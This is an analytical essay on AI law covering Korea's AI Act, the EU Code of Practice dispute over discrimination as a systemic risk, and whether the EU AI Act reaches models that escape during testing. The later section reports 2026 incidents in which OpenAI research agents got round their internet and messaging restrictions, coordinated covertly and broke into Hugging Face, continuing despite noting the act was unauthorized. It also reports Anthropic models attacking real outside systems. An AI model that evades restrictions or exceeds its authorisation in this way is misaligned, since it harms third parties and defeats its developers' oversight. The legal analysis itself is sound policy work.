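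The Act calls a system "high-impact" if it operates in a listed area and could seriously affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. The list includes hiring and loan decisions as well as drinking water, energy and nuclear facilities, so one category covers both harm to an individual applicant and harm to a whole city. Companies that supply these systems must manage the risks, arrange human supervision, keep records and, as far as technically possible, explain the results. They must also try to assess the effect on fundamental rights beforehand, which is weaker than a duty to assess it.

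A separate article covers AI systems trained with very large amounts of computing power, whatever people use them for. The implementing decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report to the science ministry. The Act does not specify how many deaths count as a catastrophe, and it bans no particular uses of AI.

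The Act's maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. If a company breaks the safety duties, the ministry must first order it to correct the problem, and can fine it only if it ignores the order. A fine of this size does almost nothing to deter a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training, so the Act relies on orders, publicity and companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government.

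### Objections to a single law

Critics of a combined law point out that the two kinds of harm require different inspections. An inspector looking for bias in hiring software compares thousands of decisions and needs to know employment law. An inspector checking whether an agent can escape needs to understand computer security and has to arrive before the test. One authority is unlikely to be good at both, and a general duty to "manage risks" may give a company too little guidance on either.

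The Korean Act uses a list of sensitive areas for one set of duties and a computing threshold for the other. A single statute can therefore contain different duties, and it can also give them to different inspectors. This answers the objection, but it also reduces what the single statute achieves, because two chapters that never refer to each other are not much better than two laws.

The remaining advantage of a combined law is in handling incidents that involve both kinds of harm. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's systems, copies patient records and disables equipment, it violates privacy and endangers lives. Under separate laws, the developer might have to report the incident to two authorities, by different deadlines and in different terms, and neither authority would get the full account. A combined law could require one report that both must read. Two separate laws could also require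 this, but only if legislators thought to coordinate them.

Dividing money and attention between the two kinds of harm is a harder problem. Suppose an authority must report to parliament each year what its inspectors have achieved. Those who audit hiring tools can report how many unfair rejections they prevented, while those who examine frontier models may have nothing to report because no disaster happened. Over time, the authority will be tempted to move staff to the work that produces figures.

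The bias can also favor catastrophic risk, because computing power is easier to measure than unfairness. A model passes or fails a test of its hacking skills, whereas experts disagree about how to measure discrimination. CDT Europe thought the draft Code of Practice had this bias. The EU's attempt to put both kinds of harm on one list for general-purpose models has been contentious ever since. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards have written about the meaning of "systemic risk" in that debate.

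Supporters can answer by proposing minimum duties for each kind of harm and a protected budget for each group of inspectors. That would prevent the worst neglect. A legislature would still have to decide how large each budget should be, with no common unit for comparing a lost job interview with a small chance of mass death.

The remaining objection is that stretching rights to cover extinction could weaken them. A right normally has a holder, a remedy and someone with a duty to uphold it, and after an extinction nobody would be left to claim the remedy. If courts had to judge every forecast of disaster, they would probably defer to governments on most of them, and they might start to defer more in ordinary cases too. A government could also cite the right to life to justify surveillance of researchers or secrecy about AI. The European Court of Human Rights sets a high threshold for individual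 climate complaints, which shows that judges take the danger of overreach seriously.

This objection is partly mistaken. An event that killed everyone would kill some eight billion people who each have a right to life today, so counting their deaths requires no new right. But the Convention does not protect people who would never be born because humanity had died out, so a law based on rights leaves out the loss that many philosophers who worry about extinction care about most. For people now alive, the difficulty is proving that the danger is real and that the state knew enough to act, as in the rubbish tip case.

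The fear that governments will misuse the right to life is better founded, and the usual proportionality test is the best protection against it. A court should demand much stronger evidence for a highly intrusive rule, such as one letting officials read researchers' private messages, than for a requirement to test a model before connecting it to the internet, which interferes very little with anyone's freedom.

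## The dispute over which risks the EU Code of Practice makes mandatory

The EU tried to put both kinds of harm on one list in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. Providers of the most advanced models must always assess the listed risks if they sign the Code. The first two drafts included large-scale discrimination. The final version, from July 2025, lists weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation, and lets each provider decide whether discrimination is also a systemic risk of its model. Several politicians who negotiated the AI Act objected to this approach while the Code was a draft. The dispute is largely about the words "specific to" in the Act's definition of systemic risk.

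### What makes a risk systemic

Article 3(65), reprinted in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". It must have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because the models reach many people or because they could foreseeably harm "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model into the products that other companies build on it.

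Discrimination easily meets the condition about spreading, since a biased model can pass its bias to every hiring tool that runs on it. It meets the condition about the market less easily, because harm to rights counts only if it also affects the EU's economy. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards want to abolish this condition but think discrimination can meet it. Employers who reject good candidates become less productive, and people who are unfairly refused credit can't start businesses.

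Most of the difficulty comes from the requirement that a risk be "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". If the comparison is always with the newest models, the standard rises whenever a better one appears. Hacker and colleagues point out that GPT-4o could drop out of the category within months, even if its users and faults stayed the same. They prefer a fairly fixed standard, such as the best models of August 2024, but the AI Office's guidelines reject a fixed level.

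Article 51 separately sets out which models the rules cover. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below that figure if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, test results and autonomy, and how many businesses and individuals use it. The Act presumes that a model has a wide reach once its provider has made it available to 10,000 registered businesses in the EU.

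R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, shows why designation matters. In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) note that R1 performed about as well as some of the most advanced models, even though, by its makers' account, it fell below the computing threshold. The Commission could still have designated it because of its many users.

The experts who chaired the drafting expected the rules to apply to only 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the final Code on systemic risk, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold or give providers a quick way to contest the presumption.

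### From six risks to four

The first draft appeared in November 2024. According to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, it listed six systemic risks: offensive hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; the use of models to automate AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Companies that signed the code would have had to base their risk assessments on this list, according to A&O Shearman's *European Commission publishes first draft of GPAI Code of Practice*.

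The second draft, published in December 2024, moved automated research under loss of human oversight and kept the other five risks. It limited discrimination to illegal treatment of large numbers of people that results from a model's own tendencies, such as when a model's bias passes into many products, and left out deliberate misuse. The drafters said their criteria for choosing the five risks included whether each was specific to high-impact capabilities and whether a model provider could assess it, so at that point they thought discrimination met both tests.

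The third draft, published on 11 March 2025, made four risks compulsory and moved discrimination to a list of optional ones. That list also included risks to privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes, and child sexual abuse material, as Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report, along with major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure. So the drafters had not singled out risks to rights, but had made almost everything optional except the four dangers they associated most closely with advanced capabilities.

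Providers still had to comply with the Act after this change. The preamble to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) said that gaps in the Code did not excuse providers from assessing systemic risks, and that following the Code was not conclusive evidence of compliance. If discrimination is a systemic risk under Article 3(65), a provider has to assess it even if the Code does not require it.

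Two letters to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, followed within weeks. Eight of the Act's negotiators signed one of them, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on it, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states. They wrote that rights and democracy had suddenly become "entirely voluntary" and that "this was never the intention" of the deal between the EU's institutions. They called it undemocratic to narrow a law through a code of practice. The signatories came from the centre-right, liberal, green and socialist groups.

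The other letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), came from campaign groups and researchers, including the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and CDT Europe. They feared that the drafters were "under huge pressure" to weaken the Code so that more companies would sign. Hacker and colleagues write that the large American companies and people worried about existential risk both wanted to focus on AI safety. These pressures may explain the change, but they don't show that the drafters misread the Act.

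### What the final Code requires

The final text, published on 10 July 2025, goes part of the way back. Measure 2.1 requires signatories to assess four specified risks in every case:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks ("cyber offence")
- harmful manipulation

The Code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include a model that deceives people, copies itself or resists changes to its goals. Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, this one sets no minimum number of victims or amount of damage. Because of the word "reliably", it could cover even a model that usually follows instructions. The definition concerns control of a model, so it does not obviously cover a society that gradually hands its important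 decisions to AI systems that can each still be shut down.

Of the risks the Code specifies, manipulation is the most closely related to fundamental rights. It means the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" among large populations or important decision-makers, and the Code notes that it could undermine those rights. A hiring tool that underrates women doesn't count as manipulation because it involves no such strategic distortion.

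Signatories must also search for other systemic risks. They list possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using examples that include discrimination and privacy. They then consider the nature and sources of each risk and decide which ones are systemic. This is stricter than the March draft, which let providers skip the search. But one essential characteristic of a systemic risk under the Code is that it is specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider that interprets those words narrowly could list discrimination as a possible risk and then decide that it isn't systemic.

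How a risk enters the assessment also affects how the provider must judge it. For each of the four specified risks, the provider must define measurable levels of danger based on what the model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. It must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest level any of them has reached so far. If the provider identifies discrimination as a systemic risk, it may use another standard of acceptability where such levels don't suit the risk. This flexibility is reasonable, since unfairness doesn't rise neatly with capability, but it gives outsiders less to check. In either case, the provider may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable.

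### Two readings of "specific to"

On the narrow reading, a systemic risk must come from abilities that only the most advanced models have. Discrimination does not qualify, because much simpler software has discriminated for years, as Amazon's recruiting tool did before large language models existed. The chairs of the drafting groups supported this reading in July 2025, when they asked the Commission to state that the duties applied only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

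The negotiators accuse the drafters of using the test for which models the rules cover to decide which risks providers must assess. In the negotiators' view, a model comes under the rules because of its capabilities or reach, and its provider must then assess every kind of harm named in Article 3(65), including harm to rights. They compare this with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which requires platforms with enough users to assess a fixed set of risks.

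The Act's wording counts against the negotiators' interpretation. The definition of systemic risk includes the words "specific to", and Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks. If every serious harm from a covered model counted, those words would be redundant. EU courts interpret a law by its wording, context and purpose, and they would probably give little weight to a letter that eight participants wrote fifteen months after the deal. Hacker and colleagues sympathise with the negotiators' aim, but they say the Act itself confuses the two choices and think the legislators should amend it.

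The narrow reading also has difficulties. The definition names fundamental rights, and Recital 110 lists harmful bias as an example of systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk because of its impact. If it designated R1 for its millions of users when R1's abilities were no longer remarkable, R1 might pose no systemic risk under the narrow reading, yet its provider would still have to assess systemic risks.

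The narrow reading, under which a risk has to be unique to the best models, would also exclude risks that the drafters wanted to keep. Manipulation and some kinds of hacking would not qualify, because people have used older models to spread disinformation and a fairly weak model can help someone write a fraudulent email.

Hacker and colleagues suggest a better interpretation when they discuss weapons. Weaker models may also make it easier to build a biological weapon, but the most advanced ones help much more, and they think that is enough. The question for any risk is then the size of

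risk from an advanced model − risk from a weaker model.

This resembles the "marginal risk" that CDT Europe wanted the drafters to consider for biological weapons. Discrimination, CDT Europe's own concern, meets the same test less easily, because the test requires evidence that advanced models make discrimination worse.

That evidence is mixed. Bias has neither disappeared nor risen steadily as models have improved. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) cites research in which larger models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against people who used it. Kumar and colleagues (2024), whom Hacker and colleagues cite, found that implicit bias increased with size in the Llama and GPT families. Hacker and colleagues also cite work which found that human feedback in training could reduce some explicit biases, perhaps more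 so in larger models. In the hiring experiment by Gao and colleagues, the oldest model favoured men, most later ones favoured women, and a later model had the widest gap.

Hacker and colleagues add that companies use the best models more widely and trust them more, so the same bias does more damage. This is true, but that reach helps to satisfy the condition about the market more than it helps to show that the bias is specific to advanced capabilities. They also seem undecided in their draft. In their detailed analysis, they conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk under the Act, but in their conclusion they say that the Act probably does not treat it as one.

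Comparing degrees of risk is the most convincing reading, because it gives "specific to" some meaning without excluding every risk on the list. Whether a risk counts then depends on the model. A provider that leaves out discrimination should therefore have to show with tests that its new model is no more likely to discriminate than older ones, rather than just point out that older software was biased too.

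### Weapons and discrimination under two laws

Hacker and colleagues would define systemic risk by four criteria, without reference to the most advanced models. The criteria are the scale and scope of the damage, whether the collective harm exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals, whether the harm might be irreversible, and whether complex connections could spread it unpredictably. They take this approach from finance, where a systemic risk is one that can bring down a whole network of banks, and from work on climate change and cybersecurity.

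The criterion of collective harm is the least obvious, and an invented hiring example shows what it could mean. Suppose 50,000 qualified women and 50,000 qualified men each apply to three employers. Each employer's tool mistakenly rejects 12% of the women and 8% of the men. If the three tools make their mistakes independently, the numbers rejected everywhere are

women: 50,000 × 0.12³ ≈ 86

men: 50,000 × 0.08³ ≈ 26.

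Now suppose all three tools run on the same model and reject the same people. Then 6,000 women and 4,000 men are rejected everywhere. Each employer makes as many mistakes as before, but the gap between the numbers of women and men who get no interview grows from about 60 to 2,000. Real tools would fall in between, since companies adapt a model in different ways. An inspector who examined each employer separately would miss the difference, which is a good reason to examine the model as well.

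Discrimination fits the irreversibility criterion less well. Hacker and colleagues say that an apology or an updated model cannot undo the effects of systematic exclusion. But a court can still compensate the people who were excluded, which it cannot do for people killed by a biological weapon.

They also compare the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, which applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must assess four groups of risks: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to public debate, elections and public security; and harm to health, children and well-being, including gender-based violence. The third case in the table, false statements that a model makes up, tests the AI Act's definition in a different way.

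| Harm | Digital Services Act | AI Act and Code | Criteria of Hacker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Covered as a threat to public security | Signatories must always assess it | Systemic |
| Large-scale discrimination | Covered by name as harm to a fundamental right | Disputed; depends on the provider's search | Systemic |
| False statements made up by a model | Covered on very large platforms, for example if they mislead voters | Probably not covered | Systemic if widespread |

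Made-up statements are hard to fit into the AI Act's definition of systemic risk because better models make fewer of them. Hacker and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-3.5 invented information in 40% of cases and GPT-4 in 29%. Both models are old now, but the trend matters because a risk that shrinks as capabilities grow can hardly be specific to high-impact capabilities, as the definition requires, even though a better model with far more users might mislead more people in total.

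Hacker and colleagues conclude that the older law is better at identifying systemic risks. It starts from the interests that people could lose, so it can cover both weapons and discrimination without asking how advanced the technology is. However, a company that only sells access to its model, and runs no large platform or search engine, has no duty under that law to assess these risks. A compulsory list of risks also doesn't guarantee a good assessment. According to CDT, an early review of the platforms' risk reports warned that the reports concentrated on what users did and neglected risks from the design of the services, including their algorithms.

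### Whether other rules cover the gap

The March version's drafters said that the rest of the AI Act and other EU laws were better suited to addressing the optional risks. A model can reject a job applicant only after someone decides how to use it, so it may seem sensible to leave preventing discrimination to the companies that build and use hiring tools. The four compulsory risks come more directly from the model.

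CDT's most specific reply concerns Article 9, the risk management duty for high-risk systems, which covers only risks that the system's provider can reasonably reduce through design or development, or by supplying technical information. CDT argues that if a hiring tool's bias comes from a model that another company trained, redesigning the tool is unlikely to remove it. This slightly overstates the problem, because the tool's provider can test the results, correct some of them or switch to another model. But it can't retrain the model, and switching won't help much if all the leading models have similar biases.

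The gap in coverage is bigger for general chatbots. If a woman asks one what salary to request in a new job, the high-risk duties almost certainly do not apply, because she is not using a hiring system. On a salary of €50,000, the differences that Keita and colleagues found between estimates for men and women would come to €490 to €1,410 a year, though variation in wording explained part of them. She has no employer's decision to challenge, and only the model's provider can find the pattern across millions of conversations.

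Data protection law covers some of the privacy risks, but regulators decide case by case whether a model contains personal data. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which the drafters also mentioned, regulates the market power of the largest technology companies and requires no assessment of rights.

Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, compared models to car engines, which regulators test once instead of certifying every vehicle that uses them. The comparison works well for a bias that appears in many products, but less well for deciding whether a particular gap between groups is lawful, because that depends on the job. It would be sensible for model providers to measure bias in common tasks and publish the results, and for employers to be responsible for their own decisions.

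### Rights in the companies' own frameworks

The drafters also wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. These documents describe how a company tests its most advanced models for severe risks and what it does if a model becomes too dangerous. *Civil society's urgent warning* covers the frameworks that the drafters cited, from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. It reports that all but one, which it doesn't name, failed to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Google's and Meta's left out bias and discrimination.

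Campaigners who wanted a stricter Code made this judgement before the final version existed. A company may also deal with bias elsewhere. Anthropic researchers, for example, have published work on reducing it, some of which Hacker and colleagues cite. Still, the letter reveals a weakness in the drafters' argument. Companies had designed these frameworks for catastrophic risk, so a Code modelled on them would naturally leave rights out.

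METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published templates that show how a company might apply the Code. The earlier one, *Safety and Security Framework*, draws mainly on the March draft and is written for a hypothetical developer concerned with catastrophic risks. Its summary names the four compulsory risks. In the November 2025 version, systemic risks include large-scale harm to fundamental rights, and the developer has to look for risks beyond the four. The change suggests that the text of the final Code gives rights more weight than the March draft did. But a template cannot show whether any real provider has looked for discrimination and judged it to be a systemic risk.

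Outsiders may find it hard to learn what providers decided. CDT complained that the March draft required providers to publish their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Under the final Code, the AI Office receives each framework without redactions, so it can question a provider that has left out discrimination, but a rejected job applicant does not get the unredacted framework.

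## Whether the law reaches a model that escapes during testing

The Code of Practice requires signatories to assess the risk of losing control of their models, but it is only a way of complying with the AI Act, which mainly regulates products on the EU market. This approach suits hiring software, which harms applicants only once an employer uses it. But an AI agent can get out of control while its developer is training or testing it, and the developer may never intend to sell it. In 2026, agents from two leading companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

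### The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It had barred many of the agents running on them from using the internet or communicating with one another, but they got around both restrictions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message on an improvised message board to 12 May and the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know that the message board existed, so they closed the routes they had found and resumed testing.

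The tests measured hacking skill, and OpenAI had relaxed its usual safeguards to see what the models could do. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Agents stuck on those tasks began communicating again and looked for help outside. On 9 July one of them took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Over the next few days agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials and "limited private data". Agents running on an internal research model carried out most of the attack, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data into a public dataset.

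Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff traced the breach to their own agents the next day. The company told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to learn how the test was scored more than to steal the answers. Some had recognised that the attack was outside their task, including one that wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning before continuing.

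METR's inquiry concentrated on the week of the attack and left out OpenAI's response and the earlier incidents in training. The three people who conducted it had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential details, although METR says it marked any removal that mattered to its conclusions.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported six runs in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the connection open, so "escape" is a loose description of these cases.

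The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 accessed several hundred rows of a company's real data and continued after recognising that the company existed. Mythos 5 concluded that it was still in a simulation and published harmful software, which ran on 15 real systems. The third model stopped when it recognised that its target was real. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes this third model as an internal research model not intended for general release.

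Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure in the models' training. That is a fair account of how the models got online, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model kept attacking a company it had recognised as real. According to Anthropic, METR has agreed to investigate these incidents too, initially for eight weeks.

According to METR, the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July and ended on 12 July, so even a regulator who heard about it at the start could have done very little. But 44 days passed between the agents' first unauthorised internet access and the break-in at Modal. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, and the two victims it managed to contact had noticed nothing before it notified them in late July. A legal duty could have prevented some of the harm only if it applied inside the company during those weeks.

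### What the Act leaves out

Three provisions of the AI Act keep research outside its scope, and each works differently.

Article 2(6), as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes systems and models that a developer builds and uses for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A university's protein-folding model would be a clear example. A model that a company trains to improve its products is a much less obvious one, even if the company calls it a research model.

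Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act, whatever the model is for, until the developer places the system or model on the market or puts it into service. This fits OpenAI's July tests of its research model better than Article 2(6) does. Testing in real-world conditions is an exception and stays inside the Act. MLex (2026), a news service on regulation, reported in September that nobody was sure how this applied to a model that leaves a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. The exception fits OpenAI's case poorly, because the Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, to collect data and check that it complies, and OpenAI had not planned a trial on Hugging Face.

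Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model in a way that excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. If OpenAI's research model was not legally a general-purpose model in July, OpenAI had no duty to assess the systemic risk it posed, however capable the model was.

None of these provisions mentions danger. They are meant to protect research, and in 2021 it was natural to assume that a model in a laboratory could harm few people outside it. The Act's drafters could have borrowed a different approach from existing EU law. A 2009 directive on genetically modified micro-organisms applies to the laboratory itself, and requires researchers to assess the risk, contain the organisms and report accidents, whether or not anybody intends to sell the result.

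### Models that developers use themselves

Besides testing unreleased models, developers use them for their own work, which the industry calls internal deployment. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. A developer might use such a model to write code, review security or help train the next model, the use that Amodei's proposed waiting period would restrict.

Whether the AI Act covers internal deployment is an open question. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) examines it clause by clause. The Act applies to a provider that puts an AI system into service in the EU, which under Article 3(11) includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". An American developer that gives its Dublin staff an unreleased coding agent arguably does this. The Act also applies to organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and to foreign ones whose systems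 produce output used in the EU. So it might apply even if the agent ran in California and the Dublin staff only received the code it wrote.

These arguments concern AI systems, but the systemic-risk duties apply to general-purpose models, and only to those "placed on the market". Pistillo connects the two through Recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model on its own can do little until someone connects it to tools and gives it permissions, which makes it part of a system. Almost every model in serious internal use would therefore count as placed on the market.

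Leaving these models out would also be strange, because the Act would apply to a simple program that the developer used to sort its own job applicants but not to the developer's most capable model.

Pistillo has less confidence in a more direct argument, that placing a model on the market could include using it in one's own business. The Commission's guidelines do give use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market. But few people would say that a company had put something on the market by giving it to its own employees. This reading would also leave hardly any difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service, which the Act treats as separate.

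The exclusions for research weigh against coverage. Pistillo reads Article 2(6) narrowly because of the word "sole" and because Recital 25 treats product-oriented research separately. To find the boundary, he looks to REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which gives special treatment to scientific research under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, but not to work on scaling up production. By analogy, training a small model to study how deception arises would be science, and using an agent to make the company's chips run more efficiently would be product development.

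Pistillo accepts that the analogy has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is pure science on an enormous scale, and EU data protection law counts privately funded and applied research as scientific. A scientific discovery about how models learn may also become part of a product within months.

Recital 97 supports arguments on both sides. It exempts a provider's own model from the Act's duties on models if the provider uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if "the rights of natural persons are not affected". An internal model that exposed people's private data would fail the second condition, so the Act would cover it even though rules based only on markets might not.

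Pistillo's overall reading is persuasive for a model in daily use at a company's European office. Its weak point is that it relies heavily on Recital 97. A recital cannot override a clear rule, as Pistillo notes when he rejects a broad exemption for research in Recital 109. A court would have to decide whether "placed on the market" is ambiguous enough for Recital 97 to matter.

Even this generous reading does not cover what OpenAI's research model was doing in July. Pistillo concludes that research and testing before internal deployment probably stay outside the Act under Article 2(8), and OpenAI was running the model in a test. If staff in the EU had also been using it for their work, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on the exclusion.

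### The dispute over the Commission's powers

The Commission could not easily have stayed out of the matter, because its press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* had promised that the rules would address "AI acting outside human control". The Commission also considers the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models broad enough to cover agents.

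On 9 October it convened a special meeting of the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. The European Commission lists the subjects as loss of control, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI systems that improve themselves. The panel's members include Yoshua Bengio and Hjalmar Wijk, one of the three people who investigated the breach at OpenAI.

Five days later Henna Virkkunen announced in Dublin that the AI Office had requested information from developers. She did not name them, but Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already sent documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the requests covered three topics, beginning with security and whether models run in environments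 they cannot break out of.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks the AI Office has no power over a model that escapes during testing. "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," he told Euronews, in an interview that Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes. He thinks the legislators never imagined agents escaping from tests, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to claim that a developer puts an agent into service when the agent escapes.

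A Commission official, speaking anonymously, accepted part of this: "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares the escape to a virus getting out of a laboratory.

Scannell's argument about the wording is stronger. Placing a model on the market and putting a system into service both require someone to supply it, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face. Article 2 also does not make the Act apply because of an effect on the EU market. Its closest clause covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, and it would be odd to describe the victim of a break-in as using the intruder's output.

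The Commission can reasonably reply by appealing to the Act's purpose. Article 2(8) protects testing, and breaking into another company's servers is not testing, even if it began as a test. Legislators who wanted a high level of protection are unlikely to have meant to exempt escaped agents. But even if the exclusion no longer applies, the Commission still needs a provision that brings the model under the Act.

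The comparison with a virus also does little to support the official's interpretation. EU law on dangerous organisms controls the laboratory before anything gets out, whereas under that interpretation the AI Office would have to wait until a model had escaped before acting.

The case for applying the law may be stronger for models that were already on sale. Once a provider has placed a general-purpose model with systemic risk on the EU market, Article 55 requires it to assess and reduce the risks, and the Code of Practice applies this duty to the model's whole life, including its development. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 are commercial models, and GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the breach at Hugging Face. If the developer had already released one of these models in the EU, testing it without adequate containment could violate those duties.

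The Commission might even bring OpenAI's research model under the law this way. Its 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as the same model. If OpenAI built its research model and a commercial one from the same run, the two could count as one model that is already on the market. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that does not show whether they came from the same run. If the models came from separate runs, the result would be perverse, because a developer that kept its most dangerous model off the market would have fewer duties than one that sold it.

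The systemic-risk duties applied in July 2026, but the Commission's power to impose fines began on 2 August, so OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot punish it for something that happened before then. The Commission could more easily punish a failure to assess risk if that failure continued into August.

By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or slip to January. According to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg's sources described a theory close to the one above, that the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Opening a case would start the procedure the Commission must follow before it can impose a fine of up to 3% of a company's annual turnover,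 but it would not mean that either company had broken the law.

MLex reported that some lawmakers and lawyers would rather amend the Act. An amendment could require developers of the most advanced models to contain them securely from the start of training, and exempt universities and small companies. It would have to avoid discouraging hacking tests, because developers use them to learn which safeguards a model needs. When METR wrote about OpenAI, it similarly worried that a harsh report might deter other companies from inviting investigators in. Punishing developers for failing to contain a test, but not for discovering a dangerous ability, would make the amendment less likely to discourage testing.

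### The Hugging Face breach under different laws

Even without the dispute about scope, it would be unclear what kind of harm the breach was. The table compares the laws most likely to apply, with the Code of Practice listed separately because it goes further than the Act.

| Law | Does it cover the breach? | Kind of harm | Who must report it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, "serious incident" | Possibly | Breach of a law protecting rights, or serious damage to property | The model's provider, without undue delay |
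| EU Code of Practice | Probably, if the Act covers the model | Serious cybersecurity breach | The model's provider, within five days |
| California's SB 53, "critical safety incident" | Arguably | Deception of the developer that shows a higher catastrophic risk | The developer, within 15 days |
| EU data protection law | Yes, if the data were personal | Loss of confidentiality | Hugging Face, normally within 72 hours |
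| Computer crime law | The break-in fits, but the intent is missing | Unauthorised access | Nobody |

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads to one of four kinds of harm (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The first is death or serious harm to health, which nobody has reported. The second is a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Even if Hugging Face's servers counted as critical, OpenAI describes stolen credentials and private data, not an irreversible loss of service.

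The third kind of harm, the infringement of EU obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights", is more promising. Data protection law is the obvious source of such obligations, but a theft of data does not prove an infringement. In 2023, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack is not enough to show that the victim's security was inadequate. The Commission would have to identify an obligation that Hugging Face or OpenAI had broken. The fourth kind, serious harm to property or the environment, depends on how much damage the agents did and whether data and servers count as property.

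The break-in therefore fits the definition badly, although most people would call it serious. The Code of Practice handles such an event better because it sets a reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, without requiring proof that rights were violated. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide from the law firm network act legal, the Code's duties to track, document and report incidents apply throughout a model's life. But the Code cannot extend the Act to a model that the Act does not cover.

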